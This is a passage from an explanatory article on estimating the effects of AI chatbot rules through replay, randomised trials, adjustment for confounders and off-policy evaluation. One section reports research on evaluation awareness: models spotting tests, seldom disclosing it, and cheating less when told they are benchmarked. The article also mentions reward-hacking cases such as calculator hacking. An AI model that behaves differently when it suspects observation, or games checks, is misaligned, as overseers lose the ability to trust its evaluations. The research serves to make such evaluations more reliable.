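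Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm being studied. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When a model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, it at first chose the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give, once the tool simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

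Outsiders can't see private ChatGPT conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that replaying 100,000 of these chats gave forecasts that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The replays even reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in live use. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents. Most WildChat conversations are short chats, and about two thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages.

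### From a new model to a new rule

Williams and colleagues changed the model, but the same procedure works if an evaluator keeps the model and changes a line in its system prompt. Flaws in the simulation should then matter less, because they affect the replies both with and without the rule and so partly cancel when we compare them. This doesn't hold if the rule concerns the flawed part of the simulation. For example, a rule about when to search the web would be hard to test with an unrealistic search tool.

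The hate category shows how much of the simulation's error might cancel when two models are compared. In simulation, the rate rose from 14.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4. In live use, it rose from 17.8 to 39.0. The simulated change was in the right direction, but the increase was 10.8 instead of 21.2. An evaluator could trust a similar result for a rule to show whether the rule helps or harms, but not by how much.

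Changes in how people talk to the system could matter more for a rule than they did for these models. People may use GPT-5.4 much as they used GPT-5.2, but a tutor that stops giving answers is likely to lead to different conversations. Replaying also keeps the old replies in the history. If the tutor has already given five full answers, the model may copy that pattern and give a sixth despite the new rule. Scoring first replies separately would show whether this happens, since no answers come before them.

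Detecting a change in a rare harm takes a very large replay. Suppose a rule is meant to cut encouragement of emotional reliance by 20 per cent from GPT-5.4's rate of 32 per 100,000. Detecting that cut would take about 16 × 0.00032 / 0.000064² ≈ 1.25 million replies in each group, by the rule of thumb for trials, though pairing may reduce the number. This is feasible for a large developer because replays use computing time rather than volunteers. OpenAI says its replays can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

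### When the model suspects a test

Evaluators also test rules on invented scenarios, where a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, a rule that works in live use may seem to have no effect in testing, because there is little bad behaviour to prevent.

Replay largely avoids this problem because its conversations come from real users. Williams and colleagues compared three measures for GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, and searched the same reasoning for any thoughts about oversight.

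| | Live use | Replay | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | over 99.9% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

Most of the live conversations that the model mistook for tests involved people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. A model in a tutoring product may therefore mistake ordinary use for testing more often than models in other products do. These replays used GPT-5.2's own conversations, but a replay could look more suspicious to the model if a new rule clashes with the earlier replies.

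Newer models are more likely to suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Models may also not disclose that they recognise a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Searching a model's reasoning for the word "test" will therefore miss many cases.

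Realistic tasks can make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that models did little better than chance at distinguishing real usage data from standard deployment tasks run in AISI's test software.

A model's awareness that it is being tested biases the test only if it changes what the model does. In its report on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that this awareness had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the report for giving little indication of how the model's behaviour changed.

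Researchers have measured changes in behaviour in both directions. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which it calls tentative, on telling models that their environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57 to 53. A rule against cheating could therefore lower Fable 5.2's rate by up to 34 percentage points when the model isn't told about the benchmark, but by no more than 7 when it is.

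Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable live situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and the results shifted in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. This is a particular danger when testing rules, because a rule's wording may suggest the test's purpose. If a line such as "never take shortcuts" reveals what is being tested, the model would behave better in the test than it would with the same line in live use.

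### Adding a small randomised experiment

Replay shows what the model would output, and a randomised experiment can show how people respond to that output. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that the two together identify the effect on outcomes. They write about choosing between models, but their result could equally apply to choosing whether to have a rule.

Let x be the context, such as a pupil's question, a the setting and M the reply. The experiment supplies r*(x, m), the average outcome among people in context x who received reply m. The theorem states that the average outcome under setting a is

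q(x, a) = E[r*(x, M)],

where M varies over the replies that the model gives in replay under setting a. In words, replay shows how often each reply occurs, the experiment shows what each reply is worth, and q is the weighted average.

Suppose pupils ask one question about fractions, get one reply and then try a similar problem alone. The numbers are invented.

| Reply | Average score in the experiment | Share with the rule | Share without it |
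|---|---|---|---|
| Clear hint | 70 | 60% | 10% |
| Vague hint | 50 | 30% | 10% |
| Full answer | 55 | 10% | 80% |

With the rule, q = 0.6 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 55 = 62.5. Without it, q = 0.1 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.8 × 55 = 56. The rule adds 6.5 points.

Because the experiment randomised the rule, comparing the two groups' average scores would identify the same effect without any replay. Replay can make the estimate more precise. In a small experiment, one group may get unusually many vague hints by chance, but replay can generate hundreds of replies to each question and so measure the shares of clear and vague hints more accurately. Researchers can also estimate the value of a clear hint from the pupils in both groups who got one.

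The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The experiment assigns the setting at random.
- Replay produces each reply as often as live use would, and only replies that could also have occurred in the experiment.
- The same reply has the same effect on the same kind of person in the experiment and in live use, and everyone measures the same outcome.
- Once we know the context and the setting, nothing hidden about the user affects the reply.
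- The contexts in the experiment are typical of those the evaluator cares about.

The setting must also affect the outcome only through the reply. This assumption would fail if the app showed a "study mode" label that made pupils try harder. The assumption about hidden user traits would fail if the tutor remembered earlier sessions and the replay left those memories out.

The formula leaves out logs of ordinary use, in which people chose the setting themselves. If keen pupils tend to turn on the hints, the logs might make a clear hint look worth 78 points instead of 70, and collecting more logs would not remove this error. But logs can still provide a rough prediction of outcomes, which the experiment then corrects, much as a small set of human scores can correct an LLM judge. A good prediction reduces random error when the experiment is small.

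Jin and Syrgkanis tested this on summaries that 20 models wrote of 48 news articles. An LLM judge had scored the summaries, and the researchers simulated logs and experiments from those scores. They measured regret, which is how much worse the recommended model's summary scored than the best one available, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | 20 randomised outcomes | 200 randomised outcomes |
|---|---|---|
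| Experiment only, in runs with 2,000 logs | 0.0170 | 0.0121 |
| Best method using the 2,000 logs | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Experiment only, in runs with 20,000 logs | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Best method using the 20,000 logs | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

Logs seemed to help when there were 20 randomised outcomes but not when there were 200. The experiment-only method ignores the logs, so its drop from 0.0170 to 0.0140 is probably chance. That drop is about as large as the gains credited to the logs, so those gains may be chance too. Across all 48 settings, using logs alone did slightly better than using the experiment alone, which suggests that the confounding built into this benchmark did little damage, though confounding in real logs may do much more.

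A second benchmark, which used software patches, showed that logs help only if they contain information relevant to the outcome. One method used logs to learn features such as a patch's size and focus. Compared with the better of two methods that used logged outcomes directly, its regret was 0.0039 lower when the outcome depended on those features, but 0.0415 higher when the outcome gave full weight to whether the patch fixed the bug. Neither benchmark measured changes in people.

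The theorem fails for conversations with several turns, because the user's later messages shape the later replies. Suppose half of all pupils are keen. With the rule on, the keen pupils ask follow-up questions, receive three hints and score 80, while the others stop after one hint and score 50. Conversations with three hints then look 30 points better than those with one, even if the extra hints taught the pupils nothing. An evaluator who found a wording that always produced three hints would predict an average of 80, when the true average might still be 65. Comparing randomised groups directly avoids this problem, because it doesn't require estimating the value of particular conversations.

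### Branching a conversation

Researchers can follow the effects of a changed reply beyond the next message by copying a conversation at one point, changing something in one copy and letting both continue. This is easiest when a machine takes the next step. In *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026), a team of AI agents prepares advice for another agent, which then takes an action such as approving a payment. Zhu froze the team's work and gave the final agent the real advice, a neutral message in the same format or no message. The agent's action broke a safety policy in 21.4 per cent of cases with the real advice, 5.0 per cent with the neutral message and 1.0 per cent with no message. The real advice raised the rate by about 20 percentage points compared with no message, but 4 of those points came from receiving any message at all.

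Software carried out each action in a simulated workplace and checked whether it broke the policy, so no language model had to judge these results. The advice sometimes helped. In tasks where the final agent needed information from the team to act safely, receiving it raised the rate of safe completion by 74 points.

Continuing a replayed conversation with a human user requires someone to write the user's next message. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play people with conditions such as depression, psychosis or mania. It held 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and an LLM judge scored how concerning each reply was from 1 to 10. The researchers then took the first reply that scored 7 or more in a conversation and continued from that point twice with the same chatbot and simulated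 user, once with the original reply and once with a calmer version.

Across 482 branched conversations, the chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the calmer version of its earlier reply. The branches differed by about 0.4 points over the following five turns, and the gap did not shrink significantly. Changing one reply can therefore have effects that a single-reply replay would miss. In a separate test, making the user's message calmer also made the chatbot's reply much less concerning, which confirms that later replies depend strongly on what users say.

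A behavioural rule could have a larger effect than the researchers measured, because a rule can change every reply and they changed only one. But they chose conversations that had already gone wrong, so the average effect over all conversations would probably be smaller. The judge also read the earlier part of each branch, including the altered reply, which may have influenced its later scores.

The main uncertainty is how closely the simulated users match real ones. Twenty-seven clinicians gave the exchanges an average realism rating of 4.15 out of 5, but a message can be realistic without being what a real person would write after that reply. The simulated users also had instructions to provoke unsafe behaviour, so they may have kept pushing when a real person would have calmed down. The scores describe only the chatbot's behaviour, so they can't show whether anyone would have felt better.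 Researchers could check the simulation by randomly giving real volunteers one of the two replies, in conversations where this is safe, and comparing what they write next with the simulated messages.

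## Why do comparisons between deployments mislead, and can adjustment repair them?

Randomised trials and replay both require some control over the AI system. People without that control may have only records from several deployments (products or sites where people use the system), some with the rule and some without. They can compare how users fared with and without the rule over the same period, but confounders can distort this comparison, as school strength did in the made-up tutor example.

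### Why some users have the rule

Operators tend to add protective rules where they expect harm. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, and people who used it that way reported lower well-being. Suppose a companion app reminds its users to take breaks and a homework app does not. The companion app's users would probably be less happy even if the reminders helped them, so comparing the two apps would make the reminders look harmful.

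Users also choose products whose behaviour suits them. Jin and Syrgkanis give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. A "be brief" rule could get excellent ratings this way because everyone rating it already wanted brevity.

Sometimes software chooses which model answers, as when a router sends harder queries to a larger model. Harder queries fail more often, so a rule that only the larger model has will seem to lower success rates. Query topic can mislead in the same way. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, imagine a chatbot that gives more facts to people who ask about homework than to people who ask about relationships. If the homework users are also more engaged, facts will appear to increase engagement, though adding them to relationship advice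 might do nothing or annoy people.

Rules also tend to come with other safeguards. A company that tells its chatbot to refer suicidal users to a helpline may also check users' ages and employ moderators. Comparing it with a company that does none of this measures the combined effect of all three. If every company with the rule also has the other safeguards, no statistical method can separate the rule's effect from theirs.

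Finally, only some users leave feedback. Suppose 70 per cent of users are satisfied both with and without the hints rule. Without the rule, 5 per cent of satisfied users and 5 per cent of dissatisfied users leave a rating, so 70 per cent of the ratings are positive. With the rule, satisfied users respond at the same rate, but dissatisfied users are more annoyed and 15 per cent of them leave a rating. Out of 1,000 users, 35 now leave a positive rating and 45 a negative one, so approval seems to fall to 44 per cent. Randomising the rule wouldn't prevent this error, because the rule itself changes who responds.

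### Adjusting for recorded differences

Adjustment means comparing users who were alike before the rule applied. Let W be 1 for users who have the rule and 0 for the rest, and let X stand for everything recorded about them beforehand. The key assumption, which statisticians call unconfoundedness, is that among users with the same X, having the rule is unrelated to how they would do with or without it:

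(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ W | X.

The other requirement is overlap, which means that every kind of user had some chance of being in either group.

The simplest method is stratification, which compares users within groups and then averages the differences. In the tutor example, the difference was 5 points in both kinds of school, so the average is 5 however we weight the two kinds.

The weights matter when the rule's effect differs between schools. If the rule added 5 points in weak schools and only 1 in strong ones, its average effect would be 3 points over all pupils. It would be 4.2 for the pupils who have the rule, most of whom attend weak schools, and 1.8 for those who don't. A company needs the 4.2 figure to decide whether to withdraw the rule, and the 1.8 figure to decide whether to extend it to everyone else.

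Matching pairs each pupil who has the rule with a similar pupil who doesn't. Close matches become scarce when X contains many characteristics, so analysts often match on the propensity score instead, which is the probability that a pupil with those characteristics has the rule. Here it is 0.8 in the weak schools and 0.2 in the strong ones. If adjusting for all of X removes the confounding, adjusting for the propensity score alone does too.

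Regression fits an equation to everyone at once. For the tutor table, the equation is

score = 45 + 5 × (rule on) + 30 × (strong school),

and the coefficient of 5 is the estimated effect. Regression can conceal a lack of overlap. If every weak-school pupil had the rule, the software would still report an effect, but it would come entirely from the strong schools and from the assumption that the effect is the same in both.

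Double machine learning uses two models that make predictions from X. One predicts whether a pupil's tutor has the rule, and the other predicts the pupil's score. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the actual value and checks whether the two differences are correlated across pupils. In the tutor example, the average score is 49 in weak schools and 76 in strong ones.

| | Rule: actual minus predicted | Score: actual minus predicted |
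|---|---|---|
| Weak school, rule on | 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 | 50 − 49 = +1 |
| Weak school, rule off | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 45 − 49 = −4 |
| Strong school, rule on | 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 | 80 − 76 = +4 |
| Strong school, rule off | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 75 − 76 = −1 |

In every row, the second number is five times the first, so the estimated effect is again 5. Machine learning is unnecessary for two kinds of school, but it helps when X includes thousands of characteristics or the text of a user's first message. Analysts train the models on one part of the data and make the predictions for another part, so that no model predicts results it was trained on.

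All four methods rely on unconfoundedness. A more flexible method can make better use of the records, but it can't adjust for a confounder that nobody recorded.

### Confounders missing from the records

Suppose that, within each kind of school, teachers tended to switch the rule on for keener pupils. Keenness adds 10 points to a pupil's score, and 60 per cent of pupils with the rule are keen, compared with 30 per cent of those without it. Keenness then accounts for 10 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 3 of the 5 points and the rule for 2, but all four methods would still give 5 as the rule's effect.

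Athey and colleagues show the same failure in a simulation of a system that selects content for each user. A regression that adjusted for users' recorded preferences gave the right answer when the system based its selection on those preferences alone. The more strongly the system also responded to an unrecorded trait that affected the outcome, the less accurate the regression's estimate became.

A confounder can still bias a comparison after adjustment if it was recorded inaccurately. When Zhang and colleagues asked people for their main reason for using Character.AI, 11.8 per cent chose companionship. But 51 per cent described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", including nearly half of those who had given a different main reason. An analyst who stratified by stated reason would put many companionship users in the wrong group.

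### Adjusting for something the rule changed

Adjusting for everything in the logs, including the length of each conversation, can create an error where there was none. An analyst may do this for fear of missing a confounder.

Imagine a randomised trial of a hints rule, with 200 pupils in each group. The rule makes conversations longer but has no effect on scores. In each group, half the pupils are keen and score 80, and the others score 50. Without the rule, half of the keen pupils have long conversations and everyone else has short ones. With it, all the keen pupils and half of the others have long ones.

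| | Rule on: mean score (pupils) | Rule off: mean score (pupils) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | 70 (150) | 80 (50) | −10 |
| Short conversations | 50 (50) | 60 (150) | −10 |
| All pupils together | 65 (200) | 65 (200) | 0 |

The bottom row is correct, but an analyst who stratified by conversation length would report that the rule lowers pupils' scores by 10 points. Only keen pupils have long conversations without the rule, but with it a third of the pupils in long conversations are not keen, which lowers the average for that group. The rule also leaves no keen pupils in the short conversations, so the average falls there too.

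In the table of weak and strong schools, the separate rows were right and the total was wrong, but here the reverse is true. An analyst can't tell which to believe from the numbers alone, and has to know whether the characteristic was settled before the rule could affect it. The type of school was already settled, whereas the rule could affect the length of the conversation.

Tone, topic and the number of hints have the same problem, because the user and the AI produce them together. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine a therapist and an internet troll both randomly assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist soon calms the conversation down, while the troll replies with an insult and makes it worse. Comparing civil conversations with rude ones would then partly compare therapists with trolls, even though the researchers had randomised the chatbot.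 To measure the effect of a particular message, Fresh and Shin suggest randomising it at a chosen point in the conversation.

Evaluators sometimes have good reason to compare results within groups that the system itself created. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) describes two models that draft emails. Both write a usable draft for 90 per cent of routine requests, but the newer model's drafts are more often excellent, so its users begin to trust it with difficult requests. The newer model succeeds at 70 per cent of difficult requests and the older model at 30 per cent. Yet the newer model's average success rate over two rounds of requests is lower, at 81.1 per cent compared with 86.65 per cent, because most of its second-round requests are difficult.

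An A/B test would correctly report the lower success rate, and a developer might then reject the better model. Comparing the models separately on routine and difficult requests is fairer, but only because Li's imaginary users all react to a given draft in the same way. Real users who attempt a difficult request after a mediocre draft may be unusually skilled. Choosing an outcome that doesn't depend on what users decide to attempt is safer. For example, a rule about hints might encourage pupils to attempt harder problems and so lower the share they solve, but giving every pupil the same test questions would avoid this.

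### Does adjustment match the results of experiments?

Researchers can check adjustment by taking a randomised trial, replacing its control group with people from outside the trial, and estimating the effect again. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with the National Supported Work programme, which gave Americans with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews his study and the research that followed.

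In the trial data LaLonde used, the programme raised 1978 earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. He then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys. In 1975, before the training, men had earned an average of about $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other, compared with $3,000 in the trial. LaLonde tried several kinds of regression and other models that economists then used. The estimates varied widely, and many implied that training had greatly reduced earnings. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to identify the accurate ones.

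In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They used propensity scores and a subset of the men, for whom they also had earnings from 1974. Their estimate came close to the trial's estimate for this subset, which was $1,794.

Imbens and Xu reanalysed the subset with nine methods of adjustment, including double machine learning. With the larger survey as the comparison, the raw difference was −$8,497, but all nine methods gave positive estimates, several of them close to the trial's $1,794. With the smaller survey, the raw difference was −$15,204 and the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. Imbens and Xu then kept only people who had close counterparts in the other group. The estimates then agreed more closely with one another, but not always with the trial. With the smaller survey, all the estimates became negative, while the trial's estimate for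 the same men was $306, though the difference was within the margins of error.

They also applied the methods to earnings in 1975, which the later training could not have affected. With either survey as the comparison, every method produced a large negative estimate of the training's effect. The success with the larger survey may therefore have been partly luck, and without the trial nobody would have known which survey to trust.

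Estimates for particular kinds of people were less reliable than estimates of the average effect. In the trial data, the estimated effect ranged from −$236 to $3,817 depending on a man's characteristics. When the larger survey supplied the comparison group, it ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102. Adjustment is therefore likely to be less reliable for identifying which users a rule harms than for estimating the rule's average effect.

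In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) ran a much larger check, using 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook, with about 7.3 million users in a typical one. They set aside the control groups and compared people who saw an advert with people who were eligible to see it but didn't, adjusting for more than 5,000 characteristics, including age, interests, recent activity and earlier purchases. They measured lift, the percentage by which an advert increased actions such as purchases among the people who saw it, and the table gives the median.

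| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching on propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a product | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding it to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step, such as buying it | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Adjustment beat the raw comparison in about four out of five cases, but the typical estimate was still several times too high. Gordon and colleagues mostly blame the data rather than the methods. Facebook's software uses an auction to decide who sees an advert each time a space becomes available, and the company doesn't keep all the information behind those decisions. Both methods did better when more of the eligible users had not seen the advert, which left a larger comparison group.

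Advertising is probably a harder test of adjustment than most behavioural rules would be. Facebook tries to show adverts to people who are likely to respond, so who sees an advert is closely tied to the outcome being measured. An operator usually sets a rule for a whole product and may be able to explain why. Adjustment is most promising when software assigns the rule using only logged information. For example, if a router uses only the user's message, an analyst who has that message can adjust for everything that influenced the router. Frauen and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the logged information is sufficient for real routers.

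In other respects, rules are harder to study than adverts. Gordon and colleagues had up to a month of data on each user's earlier outcomes, whereas a chatbot's logs may not include a pupil's previous marks or how lonely a user was before using it. A comparison of 20 products also includes only about 20 independent decisions about whether to adopt the rule, even if millions of people use each product. On this evidence, an adjusted comparison between a few products can justify running a trial but is a poor substitute for one.

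No one appears to have published a check of this kind for a chatbot rule, comparing estimates from ordinary logs with the results of a live trial. The benchmarks by Jin and Syrgkanis come closest, but they use simulated choices of model instead of real users' choices. A large developer could easily do better. Whenever it A/B tests a setting that users can also turn on themselves, it could first estimate the setting's effect from the users who chose it, then compare that estimate with the test result.

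### Looking for signs of hidden confounding

Unconfoundedness cannot be tested directly, but an analyst can look for signs that it fails. One way is to check a negative-control outcome, which is one that the suspected confounder would affect but the rule could not have. Earnings in 1975 served this purpose in the training study. For the tutor, an analyst could compare last year's scores within each kind of school. If the pupils who now have the rule were already 4 points ahead, most of the 5-point gap probably comes from differences between the pupils.

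A result near zero is evidence only against confounders that were already at work last year. The test would miss an enthusiastic new teacher who switched on the rule and also taught better. A clear difference doesn't prove that the main estimate is wrong, because the main analysis can adjust for last year's scores. Imbens and Xu describe a study of lottery winners that passed such tests convincingly. It had six years of earnings data from before the win, which helped with both the adjustment and the tests.

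Negative controls are also useful when language models simulate users. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) explains that a model playing a user has to fill in traits the researchers didn't specify, and may do so differently depending on the treatment it is shown. A gentle chatbot and a strict one could then be talking to different kinds of simulated people. Asking the simulated users their age might reveal the problem, because a chatbot's rules can't change a user's age.

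Athey and colleagues propose another check, using a reply that the AI could have given but didn't. The user never saw this reply, so its features can't have influenced the outcome. If those features still predict the outcome after the analyst accounts for the reply the user saw, something else must connect the two. In simulations, adjusting for a recorded preference removed this false association only when that preference had caused it.

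The unseen replies can also help repair the comparison. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question may get a hint one time and the answer another. An analyst can take the questions for which one reply was a hint and the other was the answer, and compare the pupils who saw the hint with those who saw the answer. The analyst also needs to know how likely each reply was, which they can find from probabilities in the logs or by running the same model again. Chance decided which reply each pupil saw, so pupils' hidden traits can't bias the result.

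This measures the effect of hints as the model naturally writes them, and those hints may also be shorter or friendlier than its answers. It doesn't work if the model always obeys the rule, because there would be no answers to compare with the hints.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis asks how much hidden confounding it would take to change the conclusion. For a trait that some pupils have and others lack, the error in the estimate is

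bias = γ × (p₁ − p₀),

where γ is the number of points the trait adds to a score, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of pupils with and without the rule who have it, among pupils in the same kind of school.

If keen pupils score 10 points more than others, bias could account for all of the tutor's 5 points only if the share of keen pupils were 50 percentage points higher among those with the rule, for example 75 per cent against 25. If they score 20 points more, a gap of 25 percentage points would be enough.

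Comparing such a trait with a confounder we can measure helps us judge whether it is plausible. The type of school distorted the raw comparison by 18 points, so a hidden trait would need to distort it by 5 points, about 28 per cent as much, to explain away the rule's apparent benefit. Someone who knows the schools might well believe that keenness matters that much, so the estimate is not very secure.

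Bounds give a range for the effect instead of a single number. Suppose we assume only that scores lie between 0 and 100. Half of all pupils had the rule and averaged 56. The other half could have averaged anything from 0 to 100 with it, so the average if every pupil had the rule, E[Y(1)], lies between 28 and 78. Pupils without the rule averaged 69, so by the same reasoning the average if no pupil had it, E[Y(0)], lies between 34.5 and 84.5. The effect is therefore between −56.5 and +43.5 points. Apart from sampling error, the effect must lie in this range, but the range is too wide to guide a decision.

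Stronger assumptions narrow the range of possible effects. If teachers are confident that hidden differences between pupils in the same kind of school account for at most 3 points in either direction, the effect lies between 2 and 8 points. Readers who disagree with that limit can substitute their own, and the rule still looks beneficial for any limit below 5 points.

### The case for observational evidence

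Observational studies can be useful when a harm is too rare for a trial to be practical. If a harm affects 5 in 100,000 users, the rule of thumb for trials gives about 8 million people in each group to detect a 20 per cent fall. Only the largest developers could run a trial of that size, but records from existing products may already cover enough people.

Comparing more users doesn't remove confounding, but confounding is less likely to explain a large difference in outcomes than a small one. Suppose a harm affects 5 in 100,000 users of products without a rule and 1 in 100,000 users of products with it. To explain the whole difference, a single hidden trait would have to multiply the risk by at least five and be at least five times as common among users without the rule. Few traits are likely to do both, but a trait much more weakly linked to the harm and to the rule's absence could explain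 a 20 per cent difference.

The likely direction of the confounding also matters. If operators add the rule mainly where users are at high risk, products with the rule should look worse. Lower rates of harm in those products would then be stronger evidence for the rule, because the users' higher risk should have raised those rates. The evidence is weaker if careful companies adopt the rule along with many other safeguards, since those safeguards would make the rule look better than it is.

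Ethics also limits which experiments developers can run. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) argues that chatbot engineers are freer to experiment than people who build decision aids for doctors, because the stakes in ordinary chat are often lower. But it makes an exception for healthcare and major life advice, and many protective rules concern those conversations. Few people would accept a trial that removed a crisis helpline instruction for a random half of suicidal users. Developers could still randomly assign users to two versions of the instruction that experts consider equally safe, but that wouldn't show how much good either version does compared with none.

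Regulators, academics and journalists face a more basic obstacle because they can't change the rules inside a company's product. They can sometimes build their own assistant and randomise its instructions, as Velez and colleagues did, but the results may not apply to a commercial chatbot that people have used for years. Zhang and colleagues instead used surveys and 4,664 chat sessions donated by 237 people. The surveys covered things a company's logs may lack, such as how many close friends and relatives users had. But the researchers measured well-being only once, so they can't tell whether companionship with a chatbot makes people unhappy or unhappy people seek it out. If companies published which products have which rules and why they adopted each one, outside researchers would at least know which confounders to measure.

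## Can logs collected under one rule evaluate another?

Off-policy evaluation uses data gathered under one way of choosing actions to estimate how another would perform. For example, a developer might want to know how pupils would have scored if every tutor had given hints, but have logs from a term in which only some tutors did. When software decides who gets a rule, its logs may include the probability it used for each user, which off-policy evaluation can use in its estimate.

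Each record has a context x (what the system knew before it acted), an action a, and a reward r (the outcome as a number). In the tutor example, these are the kind of school, whether the hints rule was on, and the test score. A policy gives each action a probability in each context. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) uses the standard names for the two policies. The logging policy, μ, produced the logs, and the target policy, π, is the one we want to evaluate. The target policy's value, V(π), is the average reward we would have seen if π had been used for every choice.

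### Weighting the records

Suppose the tutoring software switched the hints rule on at random, with a probability of 0.8 for each weak-school pupil and 0.2 for each strong-school pupil. The raw average scores, 56 with the rule and 69 without it, are misleading because weak-school pupils got the rule more often. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each pupil's score by the probability of the action that pupil got. A strong-school pupil with the rule counts five times, to represent that pupil and four similar pupils who didn't get the rule, and a weak-school pupil with the rule counts 1.25 times.

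For a target policy that always takes the action π(x) in context x, the estimate from n records is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ 1[aᵢ = π(xᵢ)] × rᵢ / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ),

where 1[…] is 1 if the logged action matches the target's and 0 otherwise. In context x, a match occurs with probability μ(π(x) | x). Dividing by the same probability cancels it, which leaves the average reward for the target's action in that context. Averaging over contexts gives V(π).

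With the numbers from the tutor table,

always on: (800 × 50/0.8 + 200 × 80/0.2) / 2,000 = 65,

always off: (200 × 45/0.2 + 800 × 75/0.8) / 2,000 = 60.

The effect is +5, as before. The same logs can also evaluate a policy that nobody has run. If the rule were on in weak schools and off in strong ones, the average would be (800 × 50/0.8 + 800 × 75/0.8) / 2,000 = 62.5. When the target policy involves chance, each record's weight becomes w = π(a | x)/μ(a | x).

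Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, trace the method to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. They say its main weakness is that the estimate becomes very noisy when the logging policy rarely took the actions the target policy would take. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², shows how much information the weighting loses. For the 1,000 pupils with the rule, Σw = 800 × 1.25 + 200 × 5 = 2,000 and Σw² = 800 × 1.5625 + 200 × 25 = 6,250, so the effective sample size is 2,000²/6,250 = 640. If only 2 per cent of strong-school pupils had got the rule, 20 pupils would each have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size of the 820 records with the rule would be about 78. As the probability of an action approaches zero, its weight becomes almost infinite, as *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions* (2020) warns.

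Self-normalising makes the estimate steadier by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n. If 220 strong-school pupils got the rule by chance instead of the expected 200, the plain estimate would rise from 65 to 69, but the self-normalised one would rise only to 138,000/2,100 = 65.7.

Clipping caps the weights. A cap of 3 makes the estimate more precise, raising the effective sample size from 640 to 839. But it also gives strong-school pupils too little weight, so the self-normalised estimate falls from 65 to 61.25, part of the way back to the misleading raw average of 56.

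### Predicting outcomes and correcting the predictions

The direct method fits a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the reward from the context and action. It then averages the predictions for the actions that the target policy would take:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ r̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)).

Predicting outcomes with a model requires no logging probabilities and produces no huge weights, but the predictions have to be right. Dudík and colleagues note that the model may fit best in parts of the data that matter little for evaluating the target policy.

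The doubly robust estimator starts from the same predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

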